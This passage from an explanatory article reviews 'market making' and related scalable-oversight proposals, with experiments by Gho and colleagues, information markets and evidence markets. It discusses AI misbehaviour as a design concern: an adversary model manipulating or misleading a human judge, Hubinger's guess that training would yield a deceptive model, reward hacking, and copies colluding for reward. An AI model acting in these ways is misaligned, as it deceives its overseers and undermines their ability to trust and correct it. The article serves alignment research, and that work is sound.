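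Another commenter gave the example of a message telling H to run out of the room. H leaves and never reads the next argument, so the prediction becomes stable. After training, M could predict the view H would hold after reading the message and running out, without anyone leaving. A user would then receive the result of the manipulation without seeing the message that caused it.

Even if developers required H to read every argument before answering, a message could persuade H to distrust whatever came next. Cross-examination would not help if H dismissed its results.

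### Questions that take longer than training

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, asked what M would do with a question that takes far longer to settle than any in its training. His example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have discussed this for centuries and are still confused about parts of it, such as whether voting is rational and what stops harmful ideas from spreading under free speech.

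If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, M would predict the view H held at that point. Dai thought that view might be almost random on a question like this one, since it would depend on H's background, knowledge and psychology. This would do less damage if H remained uncertain, but most people find that difficult.

Hubinger intended the loop to continue until the predictions settled. Dai asked what M would learn if developers threw out the questions that took too long. Suppose every training question settles within 20 rounds. A model that predicts H's view at round 20 would then give the same answers throughout training as a model that predicts H's settled view. The two would differ only later, on a question that needed 1,000 rounds, so training would not favour the model the developers wanted.

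Hubinger said the outcome depended on facts about neural networks that nobody yet knew. He guessed that scaling up the methods of the time would produce a deceptive model. If it didn't, he expected M to pursue some odd substitute for H's settled view. If M did predict H's view after some amount of reflection, he thought it might average over many possible stopping points and probably wouldn't use a fixed cutoff.

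Debates are also limited in length, and a judge in 1690 might have done no better with two debaters. But in debate the judge hears arguments about the new question and may notice that the arguments haven't settled it. A user of M gets only a prediction, which could look as confident as M's answer to an easy question.

Dai was most worried about urgent decisions with lasting consequences, such as whether to join a system of government run by AI. Hubinger agreed that the risk deserved serious attention. He hoped that more capable AI systems would eventually give better advice and that people could avoid irreversible decisions until then, but acknowledged that they might not be able to wait.

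## Tests and extensions of market making

Shah and Hubinger both wanted experiments. The few that followed all left out training, which was what they disagreed about.

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024), a project for an AI alignment course, used openly available language models as both M, which predicts the judge's final view, and Adv, which argues. It won the course's prize for scalable oversight. The project showed that the models of the time could follow the procedure, but Holmes did not implement the step that updates them and acknowledged that the work fell short of evaluating Hubinger's proposal.

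### One model in both roles

Brendan Gho and colleagues ran a much larger test in *From Competition to Coordination*. The same language model played both M and Adv, which they call the trader. M read a question and gave a claim, reasons for it and a probability. The trader then wrote one sentence meant to move that probability as far as possible, and M answered again after reading all the arguments so far. One question was whether it is morally wrong to clean dishes with dishwashing liquid. M put the probability at 0, and the trader had to support or attack that view without making anything up.

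The loop stopped after M's tenth prediction, or earlier if the last three were close together:

*highest of the last three* − *lowest of the last three* ≤ 0.2

This rule is fairly loose. If M's prediction moved from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6, the loop would stop at 0.6, even though the prediction had switched from "no" to "yes" and might have kept moving.

Gho and colleagues tested 16 models on five sets of questions and compared the accuracy of M's last prediction with that of its first. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

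| Questions | GPT (5 models) | Qwen (7 models) | Llama (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (general knowledge) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense morality | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

(The paper gives the GPT average for justice as −1.0, but its figures for the five models average −0.3.)

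Only the Qwen models improved consistently. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and 20 of those involved GPT or Llama models. Llama's 5-point gain on TruthfulQA came almost entirely from its largest model, which gained 17 points, while the other three gained 1 point on average. Among the GPT models, the lightweight GPT-4.1 nano improved on every set, but the other four barely changed on average.

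Gho and colleagues argue that medium-sized models benefit most because they can follow the arguments but are still unsure enough to change their answers. The Qwen results roughly fit this explanation. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 14 points on average, while the smallest model gained almost nothing and the largest gained 6 points. The Llama results don't follow this pattern.

The smaller changes may be noise, since the paper gives neither margins of error nor the number of questions. If a model answers 500 questions and changes 50 of its answers, with each change equally likely to help or hurt, its score will typically shift by about 7 questions, or 1.4 percentage points. Most of the GPT and Llama averages are around that size or smaller.

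### First answers and last answers

In this test, M gave its own opinion rather than predicting a human's, and there was no H. The procedure was therefore closer to a model revising its answer after criticism than to Hubinger's proposal.

In the original scheme, a fully trained M would already start with its final prediction, so it should show no gain between its first and last predictions. The Qwen models' answers tended to become more accurate after they saw the arguments, which is evidence that M would have something useful to learn. But these gains can't show whether M would learn it, or whether Adv would learn to keep M uncertain, as Shah feared.

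*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges the same limitation in its debate experiments, which also prompted models without training them. Safety depends on how models behave after training has rewarded them for winning, and a model only instructed to argue may behave very differently. Gho and colleagues also told their trader not to invent information, whereas Hubinger's Adv could earn rewards by lying.

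The market also used far more computation than the baseline. M's first answer took one response, while a full run took ten from M and nine from the trader. Asking the same model ten times and taking the most common answer, or telling it to think again, might have produced similar gains. Without such a control, it isn't clear that the trader's arguments caused the improvement.

### The claimed advantage over debate

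Gho and colleagues also state that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate. They provide no table of debate results and do not describe how the debates worked, who judged them or which models took part. The 8% figure is presumably from the most favourable case, so the average difference is unknown.

According to the paper's conclusion, debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own baseline. If debate gained more and still finished lower, its baseline must have been lower, so the two methods may not have had the same starting conditions. The 8% figure is therefore very weak evidence that market making is better.

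Other comparisons have left out market making. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) found that debate did best among the methods it tested. These included consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) mentions Hubinger's proposal but compares debate only with consultancy and with judging the answer alone.

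As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of market making with trained models or human judges, though debate has been tested with both. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves a mathematics problem and an opponent looks for mistakes, in front of a judge that may be less capable than the solver. The paper reports that this training reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its developers want.

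Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited human judges for debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy did not improve accuracy. The final figure is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but about half the judges had started with a mistaken general view of the topic.

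When language models judged the same kind of debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. A test of market making that uses a model in place of H may therefore provide little evidence of how people would respond to the same arguments.

Some of the evidence on debate may still apply to market making. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that the two methods become similar if debaters choose their own answers and the judge is a model trained to predict its own final verdict. The debaters would then earn rewards by moving that prediction, much as Adv does.

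### Reading information before buying it

Other researchers have extended market making by treating arguments as goods for sale. Information is hard to sell because a buyer cannot tell what it is worth until she has read it, and by then she no longer needs to pay. Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox.

A language model can get around the paradox because software can delete what the model has read. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) used this principle to build a simulated marketplace called the Information Bazaar. They described it in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* and published a later version of the paper as *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models*. A user gives a buying agent a question and a budget. The buying agent posts a request, and selling agents reply with passages and prices. The buying agent reads the passages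 and buys the ones it chooses, and the rest are deleted from its memory. It can then ask follow-up questions based on what it has bought, until it has an answer or runs out of money.

The marketplace sold passages from 725 research papers about language models. For each test question, the researchers knew of one passage that contained a good answer. When GPT-4 could read passages before buying, it bought that passage and no other about 17% more often than when it could see only the titles. The increase was 18% for Llama 2 and 5% for GPT-3.5.

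Inspection also led to better final answers. A Llama 2 buyer's answers tended to keep improving as it spent more credits with inspection, but stopped improving after about 50 credits without it. GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a check of 50 comparisons it agreed with two human judges about as often as the two agreed with each other.

When two passages contained the same information at the same price, buyers using GPT-3.5 sometimes bought both, unless they were instructed to first write a debate between a character who wanted good information and one who wanted to save money. The sellers' prices were fixed, so although the results are evidence that inspection helps a buyer choose, they do not show how sellers would behave if they were competing for profit.

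### When the correction stays hidden

Inspecting a passage does not help if the buyer cannot tell from reading it that it is misleading. In the earlier example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, a claim read alone raised a buyer's estimate of an event's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, but reading it with its context raised the estimate only to 0.2.

Suppose the buyer's forecasts earn a logarithmic score, as in Hanson's market. If she thinks the event's probability is *q*, the value to her of changing her forecast from *old* to *new* is

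*value* = *q* × ln(*new*/*old*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *new*)/(1 − *old*)).

After reading only the claim, she uses 0.4 for *q*. Somebody who also knew the context would use 0.2.

| What the seller reveals | Her new forecast | Value in her own view | Value with all the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.4 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Claim and context | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The claim alone makes the buyer's forecast worse than if she had bought nothing, yet it seems to her to be worth seven times as much as the claim with its context. Developers can reward the same kind of omission when they train a model on ratings from people who have less information than the model.

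### Consulting the market about its own offers

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the buying agent ask the market for advice on whether to buy. In their recursive inspection protocol, the example would go like this:

1. The buyer asks for information about the event, and a seller offers the claim.
2. A buying agent reads the claim and asks the market whether it is worth the price. Another seller offers the context.
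3. A second buying agent reads both and decides whether to buy the context.
4. The first agent decides whether to buy the claim, knowing the context if the second agent bought it.
5. The agents forget whatever they did not buy, and the buyer makes her forecast using the rest.

Further agents can check the context, then the information about the context, and so on to any chosen depth. The process protects the buyer only if someone other than the first seller knows the context and offers it at a reasonable price.

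A simpler version would use the context only to decide whether to buy the claim, then discard it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show why this can go wrong, using the example of a choice between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One seller offers the information that legumes are toxic, and another that rice is unhealthy. While deciding what to buy, the agent learns that boiling removes the toxins. If it then discards this information, the buyer will choose rice, although boiled legumes would be better. The full protocol therefore keeps everything the agents have paid for, at every level.

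A buyer who does not yet know what offers she will receive can provably expect to do at least as well with the recursive protocol as with any other that uses only information she has paid for. The proof takes any such alternative and replaces its decisions one at a time with those of the recursive protocol. No replacement lowers the buyer's expected result, so the alternative cannot have been better.

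The protocol doesn't guarantee the best purchases in hindsight. A buyer who has found a useful fact might have saved money by skipping the information that helped her choose it. The proof also assumes that the buyer reasons perfectly about probabilities, ignores the effort of reading the offers, and doesn't show that sellers will offer what she needs.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for such a market and suggest using it for product reviews and fact-checking, but they report no experiments with it. An earlier post, *reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback*, points out that purchases still leak information. A buyer is much more likely to pay for proof that Bigfoot exists than for proof that it doesn't, so anyone who sees her buy can guess what the information was.

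### Rewarding what each message adds

The inspection protocol suits sellers who already have the information and can offer it cheaply. In training, however, a model has to use computation to produce each answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore propose a separate reward for training, the marginal-value mechanism, which they describe as a generalisation of market making.

Several copies of one model send messages in turn to a human evaluator. After each message, the evaluator notes what she would now do. This could be a forecast, but it could also be any other decision, such as which of five bridge designs to build. Once the messages stop, she uses everything she has learned to judge each of those earlier choices, and each copy receives

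*reward* = *value of the choice after its message* − *value of the choice before it* − *cost of the message*.

Suppose one copy sends the misleading claim and a second adds the context, both at no cost. The evaluator's final estimate is 0.2, so the first copy's reward is −0.05 and the second's is 0.09. If the first copy had sent the claim and the context together, it would have earned 0.04. Because all the copies have the same knowledge, the first one can expect another to supply any context it leaves out.

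Under Hubinger's reward for yes-or-no questions, Adv would receive 0.3 for the misleading claim and another 0.2 for correcting it if M had not yet learned to account for the context. The marginal-value mechanism penalises the misleading claim even before M has learned to do so.

This improvement requires giving up per-step myopia, because a copy's reward depends on what later copies say. Each copy therefore has to plan for their replies, and its myopia would be as hard to check as a debater's.

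Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, in equilibrium, the first copy sends a message that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. The first copy chooses, among such messages, the one that seems most valuable to the evaluator when she reads it. The number of copies must have no fixed limit. A fixed group could cooperate to raise its total reward, but an additional copy could profit by exposing the group.

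Like the proof for inspection, this one assumes an evaluator who reasons perfectly, so it does not cover false arguments that stay persuasive. It also describes only the equilibrium and does not show that training would reach it. Pallavi Sudhir lists reinforcement learning with feedback from recursive information markets as current work.

### True answers that cost too much to defend

Even a perfect evaluator may not get the best information. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example that could apply to an engineer deciding whether to install a software patch. Suppose installing it is the right decision and worth 1 credit more than leaving it out, but she is inclined to leave it out. The arguments are:

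| Message | Cost of producing it | Her choice after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| The patch stops a known attack | Almost nothing | Install |
| Similar patches have caused crashes | Almost nothing | Leave out |
| A long test shows that this patch is safe | 100 credits | Install |

The first message alone would lead her to the right choice. But another copy could cheaply reply that similar patches have caused crashes, and nobody would spend 100 credits on a test to gain 1. The first copy predicts this reply and sends no message, so she leaves the patch out.

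If the right decision were worth 500 credits, a copy would gain 400 by running the test. The misleading reply would then earn a large penalty, so no copy would send it, and the first message would be safe without anyone paying for the test. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore hope to prove that the evaluator can lose no more than roughly the cost of defending the right answer, but they have not done so.

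### Letting evidence settle the market

When no future event will settle a question, a market can also settle it with evidence from the traders. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying traders for both forecasts and evidence. Its main example is a market on which of two language models is better at a task, with test questions as the evidence.

The market closes once traders have submitted a set number of questions. It then picks the winner at random, with better odds for the model that answered more of them correctly. Under one possible setting, a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly has a 73% chance of beating one that answers 60, and one more correct answer would raise this to 75%. Because a single question changes the odds so little, a trader gains little by withholding evidence that hurts their bet. Hossain and colleagues prove that the possible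 gain from withholding evidence or misreporting a belief can be kept small.

They also describe an earlier design by Srinivasan and colleagues that is closer to Hubinger's. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast determines how much the earlier forecasters earn. These forecasters are in almost the same position as M, except that they predict the last trader's view instead of H's.

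Evidence markets replace that final opinion with evidence that anyone can inspect. But somebody still has to check that the test questions are relevant and their answers correct. Hossain and colleagues use a language model for this and let traders stake money to dispute its decisions.
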